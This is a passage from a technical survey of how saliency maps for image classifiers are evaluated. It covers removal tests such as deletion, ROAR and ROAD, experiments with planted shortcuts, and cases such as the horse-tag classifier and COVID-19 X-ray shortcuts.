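A method can also fail in the opposite way. The two digit classifiers in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, whose pixel codings differ by a shift *m*, make the same predictions because the constant *b* in each first-layer unit absorbs the shift:

*w*(*x* + *m*) + (*b* − *wm*) = *wx* + *b*

For a single pixel with *x* = 0.5, *w* = 2 and *b* = 0, a shift of −1 changes the pixel to −0.5 and the constant *b* to 2. The unit's value is 1 and its gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input gives 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. As with integrated gradients, the disagreement comes from the baseline of zero, which represents a different colour in each coding.

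In the experiments, too, gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, gradient times input changed, and SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging. Guided backpropagation does well on this test but badly on the randomisation tests, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found that small changes to the image can also produce a very different map, even when the prediction stays the same. On 1,000 small photographs, the change that altered the map fastest was roughly at right angles to the one that altered the prediction fastest, so changing an image can greatly alter the map without altering the prediction. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

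The paper attributes this fragility largely to the network itself. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two pixel values. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradients are 1 and 0, and at (0.99, 1.00) they are 0 and 1. The output is 1.00 both times, but the map has reversed. The gradients are correct, because slightly increasing a pixel raises the output only if that pixel is the brighter one. Shapley values with a baseline of zero barely change, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505, because they measure contributions over the whole range from zero.

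To find out whether the method or the model is unstable, a developer can run the method twice on the same image and model. Any difference between the two maps comes from the method. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE use random samples, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as a source of instability. If the map is stable on one image but differs on a very similar one, the developer can make the same change to the highlighted pixels in both images and compare the model's outputs. The change should match what the map measures, such as a tiny change in brightness for a gradient or a grey square for occlusion.

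If the outputs respond differently, the model is unstable and the maps should differ. Smoothing the maps would hide that instability. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) argues that new explanation methods alone can't solve such problems and that the models have to improve. If the outputs respond alike, the differences between the maps come from the explanation method.

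## What happens when the highlighted pixels are removed?

One can test a saliency map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and running the model again. If the map is faithful, the output should change a lot.

### Deletion and insertion

Along with RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures that turn this idea into a score. Deletion removes an image's pixels step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the class's probability over the steps. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. For *N* steps,

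deletion = (1/*N*) × Σₖ *f*(image without its top *k* pixels)
insertion = (1/*N*) × Σₖ *f*(only its top *k* pixels)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a photograph has four patches. A visible face adds 0.5 to the probability of "dog", the body adds 0.3, the grass adds 0.1 and the sky adds nothing. The table compares a good ranking of the patches with its reverse.

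| Ranking | Whole image | 1 patch removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| Sky, grass, body, face | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Researchers who work with text often use a fixed set of highlighted words instead. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when those words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept. If a map of the photograph highlighted just the face, its comprehensiveness would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and its sufficiency 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero.

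Deletion and insertion can favour different maps. Suppose the earlier X-ray, with its two interchangeable signs of disease, also has two blank patches. A map that ranks both signs at the top scores 0.25 on deletion, while one that ranks one sign first and the other last scores 0.75. Both score a perfect 1 on insertion, because the first patch added is enough to detect the disease. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar split between methods, with sharp maps tending to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It favours deletion, which starts from the real image rather than a blank one.

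### Missing information or strange images

A photograph with black or grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may drop for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent on intact photographs to 0.5 percent on the altered ones. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 percent, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

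ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trains new networks on the altered images. The more accuracy the new networks lose, the better the saliency method scores. The experiments covered 18 versions of saliency methods and three sets of photographs, with between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels removed and five networks trained each time.

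Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked as most important reduced networks' accuracy less than removing randomly chosen pixels. Even an edge detector did at least as well as these methods. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random removal, but two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which calculates their variance.

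### A retrained model is a different model

ROAR tests retrained networks, but the maps explain the original one. Like the X-ray classifiers that researchers retrained after removing patients' sex, the retrained networks may use a substitute for what was removed. If the original network uses only one of two interchangeable signs, a faithful map highlights only that one. A network retrained without that sign can use the other, so its accuracy won't fall and ROAR will give the faithful map a bad score.

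Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. They also expect redundant features to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. These arguments give reasonable support for trusting good ROAR scores, but less for trusting bad ones.

Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how the two models can differ. Each example has 16 features,

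*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*z*/10 + *d*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ/10

where the label depends on whether *z* is positive, *η* is noise shared by all the features and *ε*ᵢ is each feature's own noise. Only four features have a nonzero *a*ᵢ and so contain any information about the label. As an example of the worst possible ranking, the researchers removed the other twelve first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until all twelve were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a terrible ranking.

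But the twelve features are suppressor variables, like the one in Wilming and colleagues' example. The original linear model will generally use them to cancel the shared noise, so removing them makes its predictions worse. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the twelve features don't help to predict the label by themselves, but this is a fact about the data rather than about the original model.

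### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also lets a network learn from the holes. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, and removing those pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network retrained on these images can then get every answer right from the position of the hole, so the good map appears to have failed.

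Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real photographs. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only black-and-white masks that marked the pixels to remove. Some of these networks identified the class with almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that saw the full photographs. The researchers separate the sources of information as follows:

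*I*(altered image; class) = *I*(class; altered image | mask) + *I*(class; mask) − *I*(class; mask | altered image)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. ROAR is meant to measure *I*(class; altered image | mask), the information in the remaining pixel values. *I*(class; mask) is the information in the shape of the holes. The subtracted term could cancel *I*(class; mask), but it is zero if a network can work out the mask from the altered image, which is easy when every missing pixel is the same grey.

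Rong and colleagues therefore try to make the holes hard to see. They fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four that share a side with it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four at its corners get 1/12 each. If the side neighbours are all 0.6 and the corner neighbours are all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together.

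To test the new filling, Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so the final test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips it and takes about 1 percent as long. They do not expect the two rankings to agree perfectly, because a method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

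### Blurring a map improves its score

A removal test can give consistent results and still favour maps that contain no more information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished saliency maps without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, because the blurred map is made only from the original map. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small.

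The shape of the removed area helps to explain why. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels missing were 71 percent accurate, but accuracy fell to 28 percent when the missing half was a single, randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice of pixels used any information about a model. Scattered holes leave enough nearby pixels to indicate what is missing, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird. Across saliency methods, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. The poor results for gradients and integrated gradients may therefore be partly due to their scattered pixels.

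*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its maps improved their ROAR results. Blurring might also help for a legitimate reason, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object and a smoothed map may rank regions more sensibly. But that improvement comes from general knowledge about photographs. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score alone is not evidence that a map contains more information about the model, and recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside it.

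### Choosing what replaces a pixel

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace the selected pixels instead of hiding them. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, takes the replacements from an adversarial copy, a version of the same image altered to increase the model's error. They choose the size of the alteration so that the complete copy reduces the model's accuracy to about chance.

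They compared AIM with zeros and with a version of ROAD's filling, using nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings. For each ranking of the features, they measured accuracy while removing the most important features first and again while removing the least important first. The area between the two curves is the ranking's score. A random ranking should score zero, so any other result is an artefact of the replacement.

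| Data | AIM | ROAD-style filling | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Sound, as spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Brain recordings, by time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |

AIM stayed close to zero throughout, but using plain zeros did too on images. AIM also gave the most consistent rankings between the two orders in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model, but on ImageNet, ROAD-style filling was more consistent for all three networks.

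The choice of replacement can greatly change a method's score. For sound spectrograms, the plain gradient had the highest score with ROAD-style filling, at 0.657, but with AIM it scored 0.003, about the same as a random ranking. A possible explanation comes from a linear model, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …. Setting feature *i* to zero lowers the model's score by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, while an adversarial change of size *ε* lowers it by *ε*|*w*ᵢ|. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1 and a value of 3, and another has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1. Zeroing them lowers the score by 3 and 0.2 respectively, while adversarial replacement lowers it by *ε* and 2*ε*, so the two features swap rank.

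In this linear case, maps that resemble gradient times input score well under zeroing, while maps that resemble the absolute gradient score well under AIM. A ranking by signed gradients puts large negative values last, although an adversarial change to those features does just as much damage. This is consistent with Hsieh and colleagues' results, where taking absolute values raised the gradient's AIM score on spectrograms from 0.003 to 0.427. AIM is therefore less prone to one kind of artefact, but it measures a particular kind of reliance, the model's response to small harmful changes.

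Medical scans raise the same problem. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer divides images into patches and passes information between them through attention. They removed patches by making them extremely dark, extremely bright or equal to the scan's lowest intensity. They also used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the network's attention calculations. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the attention between patches.

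| Ranking | Extremely dark | Extremely bright | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With extremely dark patches, HiResCAM looks no better than a random ranking, and even the best methods do only slightly better. A classifier that gave the same answer to every scan would average 0.33 across the three classes, so the dark patches probably disabled the classifier almost at once, regardless of their order. Attention masking separated the methods much more clearly, and the researchers consider it the most principled choice. But the resulting ranking of the methods could still be wrong, because scans with missing patches may also be unfamiliar to the network.

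Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing maps made for one class with maps that are the same for every class, such as those based only on attention. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for maps of the last layer's attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from its maps being specific to one class. The classifier was only 57 percent accurate on 116 test scans, so the methods may rank differently for better models.

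### When the score becomes the target

If deletion and insertion measured faithfulness perfectly, the best saliency method would optimise them directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a second network, the explainer, to turn an image and a class into a map with good deletion and insertion scores on a particular classifier. Sorting pixels by importance has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of sorting.

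On ImageNet, the explainer's deletion score of 0.138 was better than the best competing method's 0.142, but its insertion score of 0.611 was worse than that method's 0.638. Three further optimisation steps on each image improved its deletion score to about 0.12 and its insertion score to about 0.65, the best on both measures.

After such training, the scores are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The explainer can lower the deletion score by finding the parts of the image that the classifier uses, or by finding a pattern of holes that disrupts its prediction. Schinagl and colleagues try to prevent the second by ranking regions instead of single pixels during training. They describe both measures as proxies. They also tested the maps with ROAD, which they had not used in training. The explainer scored 0.555, the best of four methods, and the next best scored 0.543. This is somewhat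 reassuring, but ROAD also removes pixels and may share some of the same faults.

An explainer can score well without access to the classifier it explains. One trained for a different vision transformer scored 0.650 (insertion minus deletion), compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained for the classifier being tested and 0.624 for a method that optimises every map on that classifier. Schinagl and colleagues find this plausible because accurate classifiers tend to use similar parts of objects. The transferred maps may well correctly show what such classifiers have in common, but they can't show what is peculiar to one of them.

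In another experiment, the researchers retrained a classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The explainer, trained for the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle appeared on the map only after they ran extra optimisation steps using the retrained classifier. Without those steps, the explainer does not use the classifier, so randomising all the classifier's weights would not change the map.

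### How often methods disagree

Removal tests don't reliably identify the best map, and the methods can also disagree with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists about such disagreements. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which features came top, in what order and with what sign.

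The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method ranks the words of a headline as "bank, rates, rise" and another as "rates, rise, bank", their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

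They then compared six methods on models for tables, text and photographs. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, as the headline example shows, but the other measures also showed severe disagreement. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

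Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. For a network that predicts defendants' risk of reoffending, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other.

Users rarely resolved the disagreements by considering what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between explanations, although methods that agree can still all be wrong.

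### Matching the test to the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, presented at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026) proposes scoring a map by the question its user wants to answer. It sorts questions by whether they ask about one answer ("Why husky?") or compare it with another ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class or a broader group ("Why dog?"). Fur texture could explain why a network chose husky over shih-tzu without explaining why it chose dog over cat.

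Ordinary deletion tracks only one class, so it can't test a comparison. For "Why husky and not malamute?", one of the paper's four new measures removes the highlighted pixels and averages the gap

*p*(malamute) − *p*(husky)

over the steps. Suppose that hiding the eyes changes the probabilities to 0.3 for husky and 0.6 for malamute, while hiding the whole dog reduces both to 0.01. Deletion favours the map of the whole dog, because the husky probability falls further. The new measure favours the map of the eyes, with a gap of 0.3 rather than 0.

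The measure still depends on what replaces the pixels. Elisha and colleagues use black by default and report the same trends with blurring, noise and other replacements. An artefact that lowers both probabilities equally doesn't change the gap between them, but one that makes the husky look more like a malamute would improve the map's score.

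## Do saliency maps find a feature the model is known to use?

In removal tests, researchers use damaged images to infer which pixels a model uses. They can avoid this inference by planting a feature in the training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, and training a model that learns to use it. They then add or remove the feature to confirm that the model's answers depend on it, and check whether saliency maps highlight it. The results concern networks that training actually produces, whereas the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case.

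### Dogs in the bamboo forest

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

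Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A faithful method should therefore assign a pasted dog much more importance in the object network than in the scene network. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two. Kim and colleagues' concept method, which scores a named concept instead of pixels, did slightly better.

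Yang and Kim then trained ten more scene networks. Dogs appeared in every bamboo forest and nowhere else in the first network's training data, and in every scene in the last network's. Deleting the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 19 percentage points for the first network but by only two for the last. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog fell in much the same way across the ten networks. The dog's outline stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps for all ten.

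Yang and Kim also tested whether saliency methods give credit to features that don't matter to the network. A dog that appears in every kind of scene can't help to identify the scene, so it should get less credit than the piece of scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed any of the network's scores. In over 80 percent of images, most other methods still gave the area much more credit after the dog was added.

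Some of these may not be errors, because the test counted only positive pixel scores. A dog whose pixels contributed 5 and −3 would seem more important than scenery that contributed 2, although both total 2. One test is also not enough, since the plain gradient raised few false alarms but barely distinguished the object network from the scene network.

### A background that is enough by itself

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, so the network could use the background as a shortcut. On backgrounds with no animal in them, it still gave the expected answer 97 percent of the time.

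Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the right answer, using SSIM, the image similarity measure from the randomisation tests. One version spread all the credit evenly over the background. The other weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. Similarity to the weighted version ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they concluded that the methods revealed the shortcut. But VarGrad, which had the highest similarity to the weighted version, scored only 0.08 against the even one, and SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.06. These two had also done best in Hooker and colleagues' removal test. Their maps may concentrate the credit on a few pixels, which would make them look unlike an evenly bright background even if all those pixels are in the background.

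Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on these pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. The animal or the background is enough for the answer, as with the two interchangeable signs of disease on the X-ray, so a map that highlighted the dog might be right. Even a map that left the dog dark would not prove that the network ignored it, because the highlighted background still shows the dog's outline.

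### Making the feature necessary

To train a network that is known to use a particular feature, Zhou and colleagues take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability *r*, flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the labels are random, so the original content doesn't help predict them and the limit is 50 percent. They then add an artefact to every image with the new positive label. If a network now reaches 95 percent, it must be using the artefact.

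They used five artefacts: a blurred rim, a dimmed centre, a strip with shifted colours, a strip of random pixels and a watermark. For each map, they measured

share = Σ |scores inside the artefact's region| ÷ Σ |scores in the whole image|

The region includes every place where the artefact could appear, because a network can also use its absence. Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 1 for a perfect network.

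Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a share of 100 percent on those 70. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the image. A random map would have scored 40 percent.

The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, which is a problem for negative predictions because the evidence for them is an empty corner. Rising accuracy during training meant that the networks relied more on the artefact, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent rise in the artefact's share. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although developers most need help finding the ones they would otherwise overlook.

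In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised *r*, which made the birds informative again. If Shapley values divide the credit for accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the image, the artefact's share should be at least 1.5 − *r* for a perfect network, or 70 percent at *r* = 0.8. SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, gave watermarks a smaller share as *r* rose, as it should, but showed no such trend for the other artefacts.

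Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before using it to explain a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also used a model with a planted shortcut to choose between methods. In the paper's faithfulness tests, a variant of integrated gradients that uses noisy copies of the input and squaring did better than the ordinary version.

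### Credit for places where evidence might have been

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other contained a square pattern with no information about the class. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The networks classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers.

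Gradient maps nevertheless highlighted both blocks, as did integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit, except for some made with layer-wise relevance propagation. They conclude that credit "leaks" to places where the digit appears in other images.

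A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has five positions, one of which holds 1 or −1 while the others hold 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero number. The function

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅

is always right, and its gradient is 1 at every position. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that a solution of the kind that training tends towards behaves in the same way. Its gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear, and zero in blocks where it never does.

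The gradient is correct in this example, since a number placed at any of the five positions would change the output, but it doesn't show which position decided the answer for this input. Gradient times input does, because the empty positions score 0. It would not help with the images, where the second block contains a pattern.

Networks trained to resist small changes to the image designed to cause errors mostly avoided the problem, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. In the simplified setting, Shah and colleagues conjecture that such a network does not respond to values between −1/3 and 1/3, so the gradient at an empty position would be zero.

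The occlusion maps make it less clear what a correct map should show. If occlusion highlights the pattern, covering the pattern must have changed the score. The researchers' check showed only that the answers stayed the same. If the digit moves the score by 10 and the pattern moves it by 1, the network gets every answer right, but a correct map should still give the pattern some weight. The same applies to the artefacts in Zhou's experiment, because high accuracy proves that a network uses the planted feature, but not that its score depends only on that feature.

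### Rendered scenes

Researchers can control everything in a computer-generated image. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use 10,000 images of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, with about 140,000 questions about them. If the question is "What colour is the small sphere?", the saliency map should give most of the credit to that sphere. A different question about the same image should produce a different map, so a method that produces nearly the same map for every output will do badly.

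Arras and colleagues compare ten methods by the share of credit each gives to the relevant objects and the share of its top-ranked pixels that lie on them. Neither measure requires altering the image or the network. However, they work out which objects are relevant from the logic of the question rather than by intervening on the network. To find the small sphere, a network may also have to check that the other shapes are not small spheres, so some credit for them could be justified.

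*FunnyBirds* (2023) introduces a dataset of 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. A researcher can remove one of these parts, such as the beak, and compare the change in the network's output with the credit that a saliency map gives that part. Removing a part never turns a bird into another species, because every species has all five.

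### A map shows where, not what

Suppose one network recognises robins by the red of the breast and another by the texture of its feathers. A perfect saliency map would highlight the breast in both cases, because colour, texture and shape occupy the same pixels and the map gives each pixel a single score. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher has to change one property and leave the others alone, for instance by turning the breast grey or smoothing its feathers.

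Three of Zhou's artefacts (the blur, the dimming and the shifted colours) have this problem because they alter pixels that still show the original scene. If a bird's wing lies inside the strip with shifted colours, a correct map highlights the wing, and a developer might conclude that the network has learned to recognise wings. A watermark is easier to interpret because it adds something recognisable to the highlighted area.

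Most saliency maps merge a pixel's gradients for red, green and blue into one number, which loses a little information. For example, gradients of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 mean that the score rises as the pixel becomes redder, but the merged number doesn't show this.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the maps would help someone who didn't. They planted an artefact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the planted class. They called a model a "shortcut"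 model if more than 85 percent switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10 percent did.

The table shows SSIM scores for the tag in hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of an image with the tag, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
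| Normal model's map of an image with the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps of an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can find a visible shortcut if someone supplies an image that contains it. The second row shows that they partly highlight the tag even when the model doesn't use it. For dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A highlighted tag is a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag. All the methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

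The third row represents a developer who has only images without the tag. High similarity means that the shortcut model's maps look normal and don't reveal the shortcut. Only guided backpropagation scored high. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, yet they conclude that the methods fail here. Without the same figure for two normal models, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. A simpler reason to expect failure is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

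*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its evidence also comes from comparing models that have the shortcut with models that don't, but a developer usually has only one model and no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, some of whom knew about possible shortcuts, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who did not know, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who did know, the rating was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with Kim and colleagues' concept scores, which named the shortcut. Concept scores also raised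 fewer false alarms than the maps but, like tests with an age head, they work only for a shortcut that someone already suspects.

### The horse classifier and its source tag

Saliency maps have nevertheless led researchers to shortcuts that nobody suspected. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, which summarised small patches of the image and added up weighted scores. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 percent respectively, so the test results did not reveal a problem.

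Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the neural network used the horse and rider, but for some images the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised it as one, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier answered "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's answer.

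This discovery doesn't contradict Adebayo's results. The researchers didn't know about the tag, but their images contained it, and a bright spot in an empty corner looks odd even to someone who isn't looking for a tag. The edits were still needed to check that the model used the tag, since maps can also highlight tags that a model ignores.

Looking through thousands of maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a computer method they developed, SpRAy, to group similar maps for a person to inspect. For horses, it found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in portrait pictures; and tags in landscape pictures.

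SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps by hand. The network needed square images, so the software filled the gaps by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the software filled the gaps strongly affected the network's output. Sorting maps works best for shortcuts that, like this one, recur in the same part of many images.

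### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American research hospital. The networks could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two sources. They lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from a Spanish region.

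The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart. To get a broader view, DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the side markers and image edges, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered images. Because the network changed many features at once, this test could not show which ones affected the classifiers' answers.

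The researchers therefore swapped only the side markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so editing pixels does not by itself explain the result. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

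Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a link between either of these and the disease could keep accuracy high at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They infer this from the lost accuracy and from the shortcuts that might still work at another hospital, since the marker swaps don't measure that share.

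Other shortcuts have no particular location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched COVID-19 datasets for such shortcuts, using detectors for single properties such as sharpness and contrast. These detectors could distinguish positive X-rays from negative ones in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A successful detector shows that a model could learn the shortcut from the data. A developer can test whether a particular model did by changing the contrast of an X-ray and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

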